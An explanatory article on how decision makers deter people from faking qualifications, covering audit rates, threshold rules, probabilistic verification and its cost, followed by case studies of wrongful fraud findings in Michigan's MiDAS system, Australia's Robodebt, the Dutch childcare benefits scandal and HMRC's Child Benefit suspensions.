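Changing the rule avoids both checks and subsidies. The simplest change is to raise the threshold, as with the school that asks for 150 books when it wants families with more than 100. In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) measure the effect on qualified people by a rule's *social burden*, the average cost that a qualified person would have to pay to be accepted, counting zero for those who already pass.

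They prove that, for a broad class of cost functions, a decision maker can improve on the accuracy of the ordinary bar only by increasing this burden. The ordinary bar accepts anyone at least 50% likely to be qualified. As the bar rises from there, accuracy increases up to a point and then falls, while the burden never falls.

For example, suppose people's chances of being qualified are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and it costs 0.05 to appear one percentage point more likely to be qualified. If acceptance is worth 1, people will raise their apparent chance by up to 20 points to be accepted.

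| Bar | Correct decisions | Social burden |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 71% | 0.21 |
| 60% | 74% | 0.36 |
| 70% | 75% | 0.57 |

At a bar of 70%, only people whose original chances were at least 50% get in, which undoes the effect of manipulation. But the last percentage point of accuracy adds more to the burden than the three before it. Milli and colleagues recommend choosing a bar between the two extremes, depending on how much the burden matters. They also show that the burden can fall more heavily on disadvantaged groups, and that the gap widens as the decision maker becomes more accurate.

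Competition between lenders doesn't necessarily keep approval standards low. Couto, Barsotti and Santos (2026), in *Population size effects on strategic classification dynamics*, simulate banks and customers who tend to copy whichever of their peers do best. Each bank sets a moderate or a high standard. When half of the customers were good and banks with moderate standards couldn't detect fakes, every bank set a high standard nearly all the time. Good customers then paid to meet a standard that should have been lower, and bad customers faked and were still rejected.

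If moderate banks could turn away every faker, banks usually settled on a moderate bar, good customers faced no extra burden, and bad customers improved honestly. This happened almost every time with 100 banks, but with 10 banks the high bar returned about 14% of the time. Decisions were equally accurate with either bar, so a bank that looked only at its error rate wouldn't notice the high bar's burden on its good customers.

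Couto and colleagues describe a moderate bar that nobody can cheat as "highly idealised". A bank would normally need some way to verify claims to set such a bar, so the results support checking at least as much as better rules.

### Ignoring what people can fake

The decision maker can instead give little weight to features that people can easily fake. In an example from Milli and colleagues, a social network that ranks pages gives little weight to likes because they are easy to inflate.

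Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that a decision maker that relies on its rule and never audits loses at most the informational value of the fakeable features. This value is the difference between giving everyone their best feasible outcome and using the best rule that ignores those features. If a lender can predict repayment almost as well without self-reported assets, it has little to gain from checking them.

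The loss can reach this limit when the feature has a maximum value. Suppose 400 of 1,000 applicants are qualified, and their only distinguishing feature is that they have paid all their rent on time. The other 600 have paid none on time but can fake a perfect record for 0.2. If the lender requires a perfect record, all 1,000 pass, and the lender gains 400 and loses 600. It can't set a stricter requirement, so its best fixed rule is to reject everyone, for a payoff of 0. With Δ at 2, a 40% chance of detection would stop the fakers, and the lender would gain the full 400 if checks were free and never wrong.

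A lottery recovers only part of the loss. If the lender approves 20% of people who report a perfect record, faking one is worth no more to an applicant than it costs. The 600 who would otherwise fake a record stay away, and the lender gains 80 by approving a fifth of the qualified applicants. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that no random rule that deters faking can do better in this example.

When a feature has no upper limit, such as the number of books in a home, the decision maker can restore accuracy by raising the threshold. The decision maker then loses little by never auditing, but qualified people still bear the burden that Milli and colleagues measure.

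### Rules that favour improvement

A decision maker can also choose its weights so that improving is the easiest way to pass. According to *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2019 how to select a rule that leads people to put their effort where the decision maker wants it.

In the lender's example, suppose the applicant needs one more point, and the lender gives income, assets and the credential a weight of 1 each. A point costs 0.2 through fake assets, 0.3 through fake income and 0.6 through the credential. If the lender cuts the weight on assets to 0.3 and the weight on income to 0.45, a point costs about 0.67 through either fake, so she earns the credential instead, and the lender doesn't have to check anything. But an honest applicant who relied on her savings now gets less than a third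 of the credit for them and may be rejected.

*Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (2026) notes, drawing on earlier work, that this method requires at least one form of improvement that earns more points per unit of cost than any form of faking. If income were the only feature, no choice of weights would help, because raising income honestly costs 0.8, faking it costs 0.3, and changing the weight changes the points earned by both in the same proportion.

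Repeated decisions may avoid this problem. The same paper and *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026) both find that a sequence of decisions can encourage improvement in the long run without any other tool. In the second paper, people can move up and down between levels. A sequence could help if real improvement lasts while a fake has to be renewed. If the applicant had to pay 0.3 to fake her income at every annual review, a lasting honest increase for 0.8 would be cheaper by the third review. This is little help with one-time decisions, such as a single mortgage application.

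Other results depend on whether the changes people make to their features also make them better qualified. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) studies rules that lead people to make such changes. It assumes that a person's chance of being qualified never falls as her features rise. This assumption fits a course that teaches useful skills, but a false asset figure does not improve an applicant's ability to repay.

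Alhanouti and Naghizadeh's stricter threshold discourages cheating, but it can make acceptance impossible for some people who would have studied. Suppose cheating adds 10 points to an exam score and studying adds 20. If the passing score is 70, a student who would score 62 without doing either can pass by cheating. If it rises to 80, she has to study to pass. But a student who would score 55 could have passed at 70 by studying and can't reach 80, so she may give up.

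They also find that fairness requirements can weaken the incentive to improve. If a firm that ignores strategic behaviour must accept two groups at equal rates, members of the disadvantaged group may have less reason to improve. A firm that anticipates their responses can meet the same requirement and preserve the incentive.

The best rule may also be hard to defend to the people it affects. In *Classification in Equilibrium*, Penn and Patty (2025) model people who can comply with a requirement, cheat by imitating compliance at a lower cost, or do neither. They prove that, for a broad class of cases, the best rule has one or two cut-offs. A rule with two cut-offs accepts only a middle band of scores, or only the scores outside it. If cheats tend to score in the middle, for example, rejecting that band makes cheating less worthwhile. The bank would then have to explain to an honest applicant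 in the middle why it had accepted someone with a lower score.

Penn and Patty show that a decision maker that cares only about accuracy can sometimes do best by rewarding low scores, which discourages compliance. Suppose few people comply, and a bank accepts a handful of the lowest scorers and rejects everyone else. Complying then slightly reduces a person's chance of acceptance, so even fewer people comply, and the bank is right to reject almost everyone. Penn and Patty identify goals that rule this out, such as requiring that a minimum share of the people accepted have complied.

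## How much verification is needed and what it costs

Neither subsidies nor better decision rules eliminate the need for checks. A lender that relies on facts people can fake still has to verify some of them, and a government that pays cash to people who say they are improving has to verify some of their claims. The work this takes depends partly on what each check must establish.

### What a check has to find out

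As the benefit example from Das and colleagues showed, an agency that charges the same penalty for every lie only has to show that a report is false, while one whose penalty grows with the hidden sum has to find all of it. The scoring rules that Meir and colleagues use for noisy retests also require a measurement of the true value, though it only has to be right on average. An audit of recourse has to establish that a claimed action took place. A letter from a creditor might show whether an applicant has paid off a debt, but not whether she borrowed the money from someone else.

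Finding out more can still be worthwhile, because it allows smaller fines. Ferraioli and Ventre (2018), in *Probabilistic Verification for Obviously Strategyproof Mechanisms*, study checks that take place after the decision, so a liar keeps what she gained and pays a fine on top. They design for people who don't reason about what others will do. For such people, the worst result of telling the truth must be at least as good as the best result they could expect from lying. If a lie brings an outcome worth v, the worst honest outcome is worth w, and a check catches the lie with probability q, the fine must be at least

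(v − w)/q.

Suppose outcomes are worth between 0 and 1, a lie brings 0.9, and a check catches half of all lies. If the check shows nothing about w, the value honesty would have brought, then w could be 0 and the fine has to be 1.8. If the check also shows that w is at least 0.6, a fine of 0.6 is enough.

The chance of catching a lie also depends on what the decision maker asks for. Early models listed which false claims each person could make. Caragiannis, Elkind and colleagues, in *Mechanism Design*, replaced these all-or-nothing limits with probabilities of detection. Ball and Kattwinkel (2025), in *Probabilistic verification in mechanism design*, add that the decision maker partly chooses those probabilities. For example, a shop with a student discount may send buyers to an identity service such as ID.me or SheerID. The service asks questions or requests a student card, and how often a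 false claim passes depends on those questions and documents.

Their paper treats each check as a pass–fail test and defines when one test is better than another at confirming a particular claim. Suppose a lender can verify income from payslips or from tax records, with these pass rates:

| Check | Truthful applicants who pass | Liars who pass |
|---|---|---|
| Payslips | 90% | 60% |
| Tax records | 80% | 8% |
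| Tax records, plus a random half of those who fail | 90% | 54% |

Truthful applicants pass a payslip check more often than a tax-record check, but the lender could make up the difference by using tax records and also accepting half of the applicants who fail. Truthful applicants would then pass as often as they do with payslips, and liars would pass less often. In Ball and Kattwinkel's terms, the tax check is more discerning, and the lender can use it to achieve anything that payslips could.

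People can also fail a test on purpose, by leaving a question blank or withholding a document. Ball and Kattwinkel borrow an example from the economist Roger Myerson, in which a good pianist can play badly but a bad one can't play well. A decision maker can therefore reward people for passing a test, but not for failing it. An agency that paid disability benefits to everyone who did badly on a strength test would also pay strong people who failed on purpose.

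### When checks miss lies

Erlanson and Kleiner (2020), in *Costly Verification in Collective Decisions*, work out how a decision maker should respond when checks sometimes miss lies. The decision maker chooses between a new policy and the status quo, as the European Commission does when it reviews a merger. The people affected have private information about the policy's merits, and the decision maker can check at a cost what any of them says.

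If checks are perfect, the best plan resembles a vote in which people either vote for or against with a fixed weight, or make a specific claim that may count for more. The decision maker subtracts the cost of a check from each claim and verifies a claim only if it changes the outcome. If the check shows that the person lied, the decision maker chooses the opposite of what that person wanted.

For example, a manager says that an investment would bring her division 10. Checking this claim costs 2, so it counts for 8, while a plain vote in favour would count for 3. If everyone else's views add up to −5, the investment is approved only because of her claim, so the decision maker checks it. If they add up to −1, a plain vote would have been enough, so no check is needed.

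Erlanson and Kleiner then assume that a check reveals the truth only with some probability and otherwise returns whatever the person reported. Such a check can miss a lie but never flags a truthful person, so the false-flag ratio α is zero. Checking the same person again reveals nothing new.

When checks miss some lies, the decision maker has to subtract more from a claim, namely the cost of a check divided by the share of lies it catches. If a check costs 2 and catches half of all lies, the manager's claim of 10 counts for 6. If it catches only a quarter, the claim counts for 2, so the decision maker does better with a plain vote.

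Missed lies can also limit how often any claim may succeed, even if the decision maker checks every strong claim. Suppose checks catch 60% of lies and the weakest supporters get their way 30% of the time. If strong claims succeeded more than 0.3/(1 − 0.6) = 75% of the time, weak supporters would gain by exaggerating, because the 40% of lies that checks miss would succeed as often as true claims.

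Checking only the claims that change the outcome is also no longer enough. A weak supporter who changes the outcome by exaggerating would have lost by telling the truth, so she loses nothing if the check catches her and wins if it doesn't. The decision maker must therefore sometimes check people who would have won anyway, because they have something to lose.

The lender faces a similar limit. To deter an applicant from faking assets, it must check a quarter of applications if a check catches a lie 80% of the time, and half if a check catches a lie 40% of the time. At 15%, even checking every application isn't enough unless the lender raises Δ from 2 to about 2.7.

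Some people may be impossible to check. Ferraioli and Ventre consider a council that will build a bridge only if enough residents value it highly. A resident who values it highly may get no bridge if she says so but few others do, and may get one if she hides it but many others speak up. Her worst result from honesty is worse than her best result from lying, so under the paper's standard the council must be able to check her. The same applies to most people who speak before the result is nearly settled.

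Ferraioli and Ventre prove that in some versions of this problem, the share of residents the council must be able to check approaches 100% as the number of residents grows. This result is largely due to the strict standard, since a resident who values the bridge highly can't actually gain by hiding that.

### How many lies to tolerate

Preventing the last few lies may cost too much, even when a decision maker could deter everyone. The people who would lose least if caught are the hardest to deter. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that a firm that must check everyone at the same rate should usually deter only the people with the most to lose.

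Suppose 1,000 loan applicants would fake their assets if nobody checked. D is 0.4 for all of them, but Δ is spread evenly between 1 and 5. Deterring one applicant is worth 1 to the bank, and each percentage point of detection costs the bank 25.

| Detection probability | Applicants deterred | Cost of checks | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 250 | 250 | 0 |
| 20% | 750 | 500 | 250 |
| 30% | 917 | 750 | 167 |
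| 40% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

The best checking rate is 20%, even though 250 people still fake at that rate, so remaining fakes don't show that the checks have failed. When the bank has several facts to check, it should use each extra check on the fact where it would prevent the most harm, which may not be the one people could exaggerate the most.

### Testing whether an audit plan works

Before an agency announces an audit plan, it may want to know whether the plan will keep everyone truthful. Estornell and colleagues show that finding this out can be much harder than carrying out the plan. The problem is *#P-hard* even with two applicants, and even when the best plan is easy to carry out. This means it is at least as hard as counting every solution to a large logic puzzle, which nobody knows how to do quickly in all cases.

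A liar's chance of an audit depends on how many other people submit suspicious reports. Suppose two households apply for housing and the agency can audit only one. The agency has three yes-or-no facts on record about each household, and each household reports a fourth. To qualify, a household needs a yes on the reported fact and on at least two of the recorded ones.

If all combinations are equally likely, four of the eight possible records qualify, and half of the households with those records can truthfully report a yes. The other household therefore has a 25% chance of also submitting a suspicious report. If it does, the agency audits a liar half of the time. If it doesn't, the agency always audits her. Her chance of an audit is 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 87.5%, so a fine worth a seventh of the housing removes the incentive to lie.

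With three recorded yes-or-no facts, the agency can check all eight possible records by hand. But 60 facts allow more than a billion billion possible records, and if the rule is complicated, there may be no quick way to count the ones that qualify.

An agency that can recognise suspicious reports can instead estimate the incentive to lie by simulating many random groups of applicants and averaging the results. More simulations make the estimate more accurate. The agency still can't always tell a tiny incentive from none, but a slightly larger fine would offset it. Exact answers are also easy to compute for some common scoring rules, including logistic ones, if the agency uses a fixed cut-off and the applicants' features follow a simple enough distribution.

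### Choosing what to check on a fixed budget

Deciding which facts to check can also be hard, because many people can fake more than one. Consider five groups of loan applicants, each able to fake either of two facts:

- income or assets
- income or employment
- assets or employment
- employment or rent history
- rent history or education.

Faking costs 1, honest improvement costs 2 and Δ is 2, so D is 1. To deter a group, the bank has to detect fakes of each of the group's two facts at least 50% of the time, since the group would otherwise fake the one with the lower detection rate. The bank's budget limits the sum of the five detection rates to 150%.

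| Detection rates | Groups deterred |
|---|---|
| 50% for income, assets and employment | 3 |
| 50% for employment, rent history and education | 2 |
| 50% for income, assets and rent history | 1 |
| 30% for all five facts | 0 |

The bank could draw a diagram with a point for each fact and a line for each group, joining the two facts that the group can fake, and then look for the three points with the most lines between them. Computer scientists call this the *densest k-subgraph* problem. It is NP-hard, so nobody knows a fast method that always finds the answer. With five facts there are only ten sets of three to compare, but there are about 126 trillion ways to choose 25 facts out of 50. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti use diagrams like this to prove that the bank's problem is NP-hard too. Under a standard assumption about computation, no fast method can even guarantee a result within a fixed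 factor of the best.

Computers can quickly solve the problem if the bank can buy as many checks as it wants at a fixed price, because checks then reinforce each other. Checking assets is worth more once the bank also checks income, since the first group stops faking only when the bank checks both. The bank can also combine two good plans, and the combination deters every group that either plan would have deterred. A cap makes the problem harder because it may rule out the combination, as it would for the first two plans in the table.

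A lender that buys income records one at a time pays close to a fixed price per check, while a benefit agency with 20 investigators has a cap on how many checks it can make. The problem is still manageable under a cap when there are only a few facts to check. The fast method may fail even with a fixed price if the lender also values catching people who fake their information despite the risk of an audit.

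### Finding the right rates by trial

So far the bank has known how tempting each fake is. If it doesn't, it has to try different detection rates and see how well each one works. This is slow because the bank never learns what a deterred applicant would otherwise have done. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti measure how much the bank loses in total by having to learn, compared with using the best fixed rates from the start.

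The total loss depends on how the gains from faking are distributed. If each applicant can fake only one fact and the gains are spread smoothly, with small gains more common than large ones, the loss grows roughly with the square root of the number of applicants, T. If the gains are bunched at particular values, the loss can grow with T^(2/3), because a verification rate slightly too low for a bunch deters nobody in it, and the bank has to find each rate at which deterrence jumps. Ignoring constant factors, the loss for a million applicants is about 1,000 in the smooth case and 10,000 in the bunched case.

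When applicants can choose between two fakes, small experiments can be misleading. Suppose every applicant can fake either income or assets, and the two gains are independent and spread evenly between 0 and Δ. If the bank detects income fakes with probability p₁ and asset fakes with probability p₂, it deters a share p₁p₂ of applicants. If full detection of either fake costs 0.3 per applicant, the bank's net gain is

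p₁p₂ − 0.3(p₁ + p₂).

The bank loses 0.05 per applicant when both rates are 10% or both are 50%, and gains 0.4 when both are 100%. A bank that raised its rates gradually might give up long before reaching rates that produced a gain. Applicants who came back regularly could also mislead the bank by changing how often they faked during the trial.

But repeated dealings can reduce the number of checks. Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet (2025), in *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors*, study a planner who repeatedly gives a resource to one of K agents, as a food bank might with donated food. The planner can't charge money and doesn't know how much each agent tends to value the resource. After giving it away, she can audit the winner to learn how much the winner truly values it, but she can't take it back, so a liar only risks doing worse in later rounds.

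In Dai and colleagues' scheme, the planner adjusts her audits as she learns and lets agents flag estimates that seem biased. The total welfare loss stays below a limit that doesn't depend on the number of rounds, and the expected number of audits grows only logarithmically with that number. The paper's bound on audits roughly doubles when the rounds increase from 1,000 to a million, but it grows eightfold when the number of agents doubles. But the scheme can't discipline someone who applies for only one mortgage, because they have no later rounds to lose.

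### Auditing Medicare payments

The US government pays private insurers to cover people in Medicare, its health programme for people aged 65 and over. Insurers report their members' diagnoses, and a public formula converts the diagnoses into payments. Some insurers report diagnoses that patients don't have, an illegal practice called *upcoding*. According to a 2022 report to Congress cited in *Who's Gaming the System?* (Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues, 2024), upcoding costs taxpayers more than $12 billion a year. The government spent $100.7 million on audits in 2023, less than 1% of that amount.

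The comparison doesn't show how much another dollar spent on audits would save. But the paper notes that audits often miss fraud and that penalties for upcoding are rare. If an insurer is seldom caught, and seldom penalized when caught, both p and Δ are low, so its expected loss from upcoding is small.

Chang and colleagues propose a way to choose whom to audit without examples of proven fraud. Each insurer in their model has its own reluctance to upcode, λ. If d\* is the true rate of a diagnosis among its members, the insurer chooses the reported rate d that maximises

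R(d) − λc(d − d\*),

where R is the payment and c is the cost of exaggerating.

An auditor sees d but not d\*, so she can't work out λ. In one of the paper's examples, the first insurer reports that 10% of its members have a condition when only 5% do. The second reports about 14% when the true rate is 12%. An auditor who went by reported rates would start with the second insurer, although the first exaggerates more.

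The proposed method therefore estimates what different insurers would report for the same patients. The auditor fits a statistical model of how reported diagnoses depend on patients' characteristics and on the insurer, then changes only the insurer and ranks insurers by the difference in predicted diagnoses. If the first insurer in the example covered the second one's members, it would report 17%.

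For the ranking to be right, the data must include every difference between patients that affects both their diagnoses and their choice of insurer, and all remaining differences in reporting must come from upcoding. An insurer whose doctors were better at finding illness would appear to be upcoding.

Chang and colleagues tested several versions of the method on simulated data with 20 agents. When the agents' populations differed strongly, seven audits guided by the best version found 86% of the five worst offenders on average, compared with 52% for a method that looks for unusual data. Ranking agents by payments could do worse than choosing them at random. But when the populations were alike, the best version did no better than the search for unusual data.

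Data on private insurers' claims are not widely available, so the real-world test ranked US states instead. It looked at 2019 diabetes diagnoses in the records of 37,893 people in a part of Medicare that pays healthcare providers for each service. States that ranked higher for likely upcoding tended to have more for-profit providers, but the relationship was weak. The strongest positive correlation was 0.29, with a p-value of 0.036. The analysis compared the ranking with 104 state statistics, and chance alone would produce about five p-values below 0.05 in that many comparisons.

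The results therefore don't show that the method can identify insurers that upcode. Chang and colleagues recommend running it alongside existing audits at first, without acting on its rankings. Auditors could use a good ranking to choose which insurers to audit, but they would still have to compare reported diagnoses with medical records.

### When documents become cheap to forge

Software that generates realistic payslips, receipts or identity documents makes faking cheaper, which raises D. It can also make fakes harder for a lender to spot, which lowers p for the same number of checks.

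In the lender's example, faking income costs 0.3 and earning the credential costs 0.6, so D is 0.3. With Δ at 2, the bank needs a 15% detection probability. Suppose an image generator cuts the cost of a convincing payslip to 0.05, which raises D to 0.55 and the required detection probability to 27.5%. Suppose also that the share of false payslips a check catches falls from 80% to 40%. For 10,000 applications, the number of checks the bank needs is:

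| | Each check catches 80% | Each check catches 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Faking costs 0.3 | 1,875 | 3,750 |
| Faking costs 0.05 | 3,438 | 6,875 |

Cheaper faking alone can raise the detection probability the bank needs only so far. Even if a fake payslip cost nothing, D would be 0.6 and the bank would need a 30% detection probability, twice the original figure. Weaker checks can make the required probability impossible to reach. If a check caught only a quarter of false payslips, the bank could not reach a 27.5% detection probability even by checking every application.

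The bank may then do better to check incomes directly with the employer or the tax office, whose records a forged payslip doesn't alter. If this caught 80% of false incomes, the bank would need 3,438 checks instead of 6,875. It would save money as long as each of these checks cost less than twice as much as inspecting a payslip.

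## How often truthful people are wrongly penalised

Even a fairly accurate check can flag mostly truthful people if few people lie. Suppose a benefit agency has 10,000 claimants and 2% of them lie. Its check catches 90% of liars and flags 5% of truthful claimants. The agency flags 180 of the 200 liars and 490 of the 9,800 truthful people, so 73% of those it flags are innocent. The share falls as lying becomes more common:

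| Claimants who lie | Liars flagged | Truthful people flagged | Share of flagged people who are innocent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 85% |
| 2% | 180 | 490 | 73% |
| 5% | 450 | 475 | 51% |
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 33% |
| 20% | 1,800 | 400 | 18% |

The check is equally accurate in every row, with a false-flag ratio α of 0.05/0.9, or about 0.056. If a share ℓ of claimants lie, the innocent share of those flagged is

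α(1 − ℓ) / [α(1 − ℓ) + ℓ].

Successful deterrence therefore raises the innocent share, although the agency flags hardly any more truthful people.

If the agency gives all 670 flagged people a second, equally accurate check before penalising anyone, it upholds the flags on 162 liars and about 25 truthful people, and the innocent share of those penalised drops to 13%. This calculation assumes that the two checks' errors are independent, but an investigator who consults the same misleading record will probably repeat the first check's mistake.

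A smaller fine makes each mistake less harmful but doesn't prevent mistakes. In real cases, a bad inference, a missing check and a harsh penalty often occur together, so it takes some work to tell how much each contributed.

### Michigan's unemployment fraud findings

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using a computer system called MiDAS to find fraud. MiDAS compared people's benefit claims with the wages their employers reported each quarter. The agency asked employers to itemise those wages by week. If an employer didn't, MiDAS divided the quarter's pay equally among 13 weeks, according to an opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan.

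Suppose a woman earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, loses her job and claims benefits for the other eight. The formula spreads her pay evenly over all 13 weeks, at $500 a week, so she appears to have hidden earnings in every week of her claim, even though everything she told the agency was true.

MiDAS then sent the claimant a questionnaire. Failing to return it or choosing certain multiple-choice answers led to a fraud finding, according to Justia's summary of a federal appeal, *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). The agency collected the fourfold penalty by garnishing wages and intercepting tax refunds, according to an earlier ruling in the same case recounted in Midpage's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019).

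*Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), a Michigan Supreme Court case, describes two of the people the agency accused. In December 2014 the agency told Grant Bauserman that he owed $19,910. He protested on time, but the agency took his tax refund the following June. In September 2015 it concluded that he had been eligible and had concealed nothing, and it later returned his money. Another claimant, Teddy Broe, missed the agency's notices because they went to an online account that he had stopped using when his benefits ended. The agency billed him more than $8,000 before reversing its decision.

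Published error rates for MiDAS range from 44% to 93% because they describe different groups of cases. A state auditor found that the fraud finding was upheld in only 8% of appeals (Open Minds, *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud*, 2017). The 93% figure comes from the state unemployment agency's first review (FOX 17, *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions*, 2016). The results of its final review, which covered unappealed findings from October 2013 to August 2015, are in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

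| Cases | Number | Fraud findings overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals examined by the state auditor | Not given | 92% |
| First agency review | 22,427 | 93% |
| Final review, decided by computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Final review, with an investigator involved | 22,589 | 44% |

The final review is the best guide to the whole system. Appeals are a poor sample because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. Together, the last two rows imply that the agency reversed about 44,000 of 62,784 findings, or 70%.

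The Talent Investment Agency reported that in most reversals the claimant had been overpaid but had not intended to commit fraud. These claimants owed a repayment but not a fourfold penalty. Others may have escaped a penalty they deserved, because the agency reversed findings based on averaged wages unless an employer supplied a weekly breakdown, and employers often didn't. The 70% figure is therefore the share of findings the agency could not support, which is larger than the share of accused people who owed nothing.

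Human involvement seems to have helped, but less than the gap between 85% and 44% suggests. The computer referred some cases to investigators and decided others itself, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Investigators also worked with the same faulty inference. By May 2017 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had overturned 6,872 findings that staff had some part in. In 72% of these it had averaged the person's wages over a quarter, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). An investigator could have avoided that error only by finding out what the claimant earned each week.

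The accusations from this period involved 49,910 people, and the agency said it was refunding more than $20.8 million. Many people were owed no refund because the agency had not yet collected anything from them. Only 13% of the cases reversed in reviews completed between January and May 2017 led to a refund.

Compensation took longer. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court held that people could sue the state for damages if it violated their right to due process. At that stage the court had to assume that the claimants' allegations were true, so it did not rule on whether the agency had violated that right. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement later that year, and a court gave final approval in January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024).

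Only 3,206 people qualified for Michigan's settlement over false accusations of unemployment fraud. WXYZ's *3,000 Michiganders will finally be reimbursed after wrongfully accused of unemployment fraud* reports that they would recover about $5.2 million in losses and share another $3 million equally, about $936 each. Some would also receive hardship awards, and lawyers' fees came to about $6.6 million. A 2019 ruling had reduced the number of eligible people, as the State of Michigan acknowledged in *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud* (2022). The ruling started the six-month period for filing a claim when the agency first took a person's property, so people who learned of the problem late could lose their claim.

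Michigan later agreed to pay about $55 million to settle another dispute, with people it had approved for benefits during the pandemic and then told to repay them, according to LegalReader's *Michigan Settles Pandemic-Era Unemployment Lawsuit* (2025). The agreement also allowed the agency to resume collecting from people who had committed fraud or been overpaid for other reasons, which the dispute had delayed for years.

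### Robodebt

Australia's government made a similar inference from annual incomes. Its Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, was meant to recover welfare overpayments from as far back as the 2010–11 financial year. The scheme relied heavily on income averaging, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, the country's financial regulator. The welfare department took the income that a person's employers had reported to the tax office and spread it evenly over the fortnights of the year, even though benefits depended on what the person earned in each fortnight.

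For example, someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then claimed benefits for six months would appear to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight of the claim. The method was accurate only for people with a steady income. People often claim benefits because their income has stopped or varies, so the method was least reliable for the people it covered.

Australia's Robodebt scheme raised an estimated A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, an average of about A$4,000 each, according to *Accountability and justice*, an Australian Senate committee's report. The government pursued about 381,000 of them, often through private debt collectors, to repay almost A$752 million. The *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims higher, at more than 500,000.

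Robodebt's main fault was that it inferred debts from averaged income. Catherine Holmes, who led the official inquiry, called income averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable" in her preface, quoted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). To correct an averaged figure, a reviewer would have needed other evidence, such as payslips. Most of the harm came from debts that the government had no basis for claiming, so milder penalties would have done little to reduce it.

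The scheme also put the burden of correcting errors on the people it accused. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that disability, disadvantage or distress left some of them unable to respond to the letters. Others appealed, and many tribunal decisions rejected income averaging, but the government kept using the method on everyone else until late 2019.

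In November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaged income. It settled a class action in 2020 and reduced to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. The settlement included A$112 million in compensation, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million.

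This blanket cancellation makes it hard to compare Robodebt's error rate with Michigan's. All the debts based on averaging were wrong in a legal sense, because the evidence could not support them, but some of these people may still have been overpaid. The cancellation meant that the government did not have to find out who had been, and that truthful people did not have to produce old payslips.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

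In the Netherlands, small errors could leave parents with large debts. The Dutch tax administration paid parents advances towards the cost of childcare, and parents had to pay part of it themselves. If a parent could not prove that she had paid her whole share, the administration could reclaim the entire year's benefit. A parent who had received €9,000 and lacked proof of her last €200 could therefore owe all €9,000. Many families ended up owing tens of thousands of euros.

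The office chose whom to investigate partly with a risk model that scored applications. In its 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines*, Amnesty International found that the model treated not having Dutch nationality as a sign of higher risk. Staff reviewed high-scoring applications, but the system didn't show them why a score was high. The office also investigated groups of parents together because they used a childcare agency that it suspected of fraud, treating the agency's conduct as evidence about the parents.

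Human review did not prevent the harm, because officials and courts believed that the law required full repayment. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading for years, until October 2019. A parliamentary inquiry published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. The Dutch data protection authority later fined the tax administration €2.75 million for its unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data.

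The government offered recognised victims at least €30,000 each. About 69,000 parents applied, and officials have recognised more than half of them. Parents could qualify if the office had treated them with bias or had applied the rules too harshly to a real mistake, so the total doesn't measure how many were falsely accused. More accurate checks would have helped parents whom the office wrongly suspected, but not the parent with €200 of missing receipts, who needed a proportionate penalty.

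### Child Benefit and airline records

In 2025 HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, suspended Child Benefit for 23,794 claimants because travel records suggested that they had moved abroad. The Home Office, which runs the border, had checked HMRC's claimants against airlines' passenger data and returned the names of people who seemed to have been away for at least 12 weeks. The main account of this is the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026).

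Airlines send passenger data before a flight, so someone who cancelled a trip could appear to have left. The data also covered only flights, so someone who flew out and returned by ferry could appear never to have come back. One family in the records had stayed behind because their child had a seizure at the departure gate, according to The Detail's *'Disastrous' anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*.

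HMRC knew that the records could not establish where someone lived. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff first checked payroll records for evidence that the claimant was still working in the UK, and dropped the case if they found it. Those staff were not available for the full rollout, so HMRC used temporary workers. It judged the payroll check too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the process. The Home Office's search also covered five years instead of 12 months, which HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun. As a result, some parents came under suspicion for absences that ended before their child was born.

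| | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Cases investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Cleared by payroll records | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Otherwise confirmed as eligible | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Found ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Unresolved in April 2026 | 0 | 628 (3%) |

In the pilot, the 527 people whom payroll records cleared kept their payments, but in the rollout 5,327 such people lost theirs. Moving the check therefore accounts for up to 38% of the 14,156 wrongful suspensions. The other 8,829 eligible claimants would probably have lost their payments anyway, because payroll records did not clear them. The weakness of the travel data therefore did more harm than moving the check.

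HMRC staff, rather than an automated system, opened each enquiry, suspended each payment and judged the evidence that families sent in. Human decision-making offered little protection when staff had no better evidence than the travel record.

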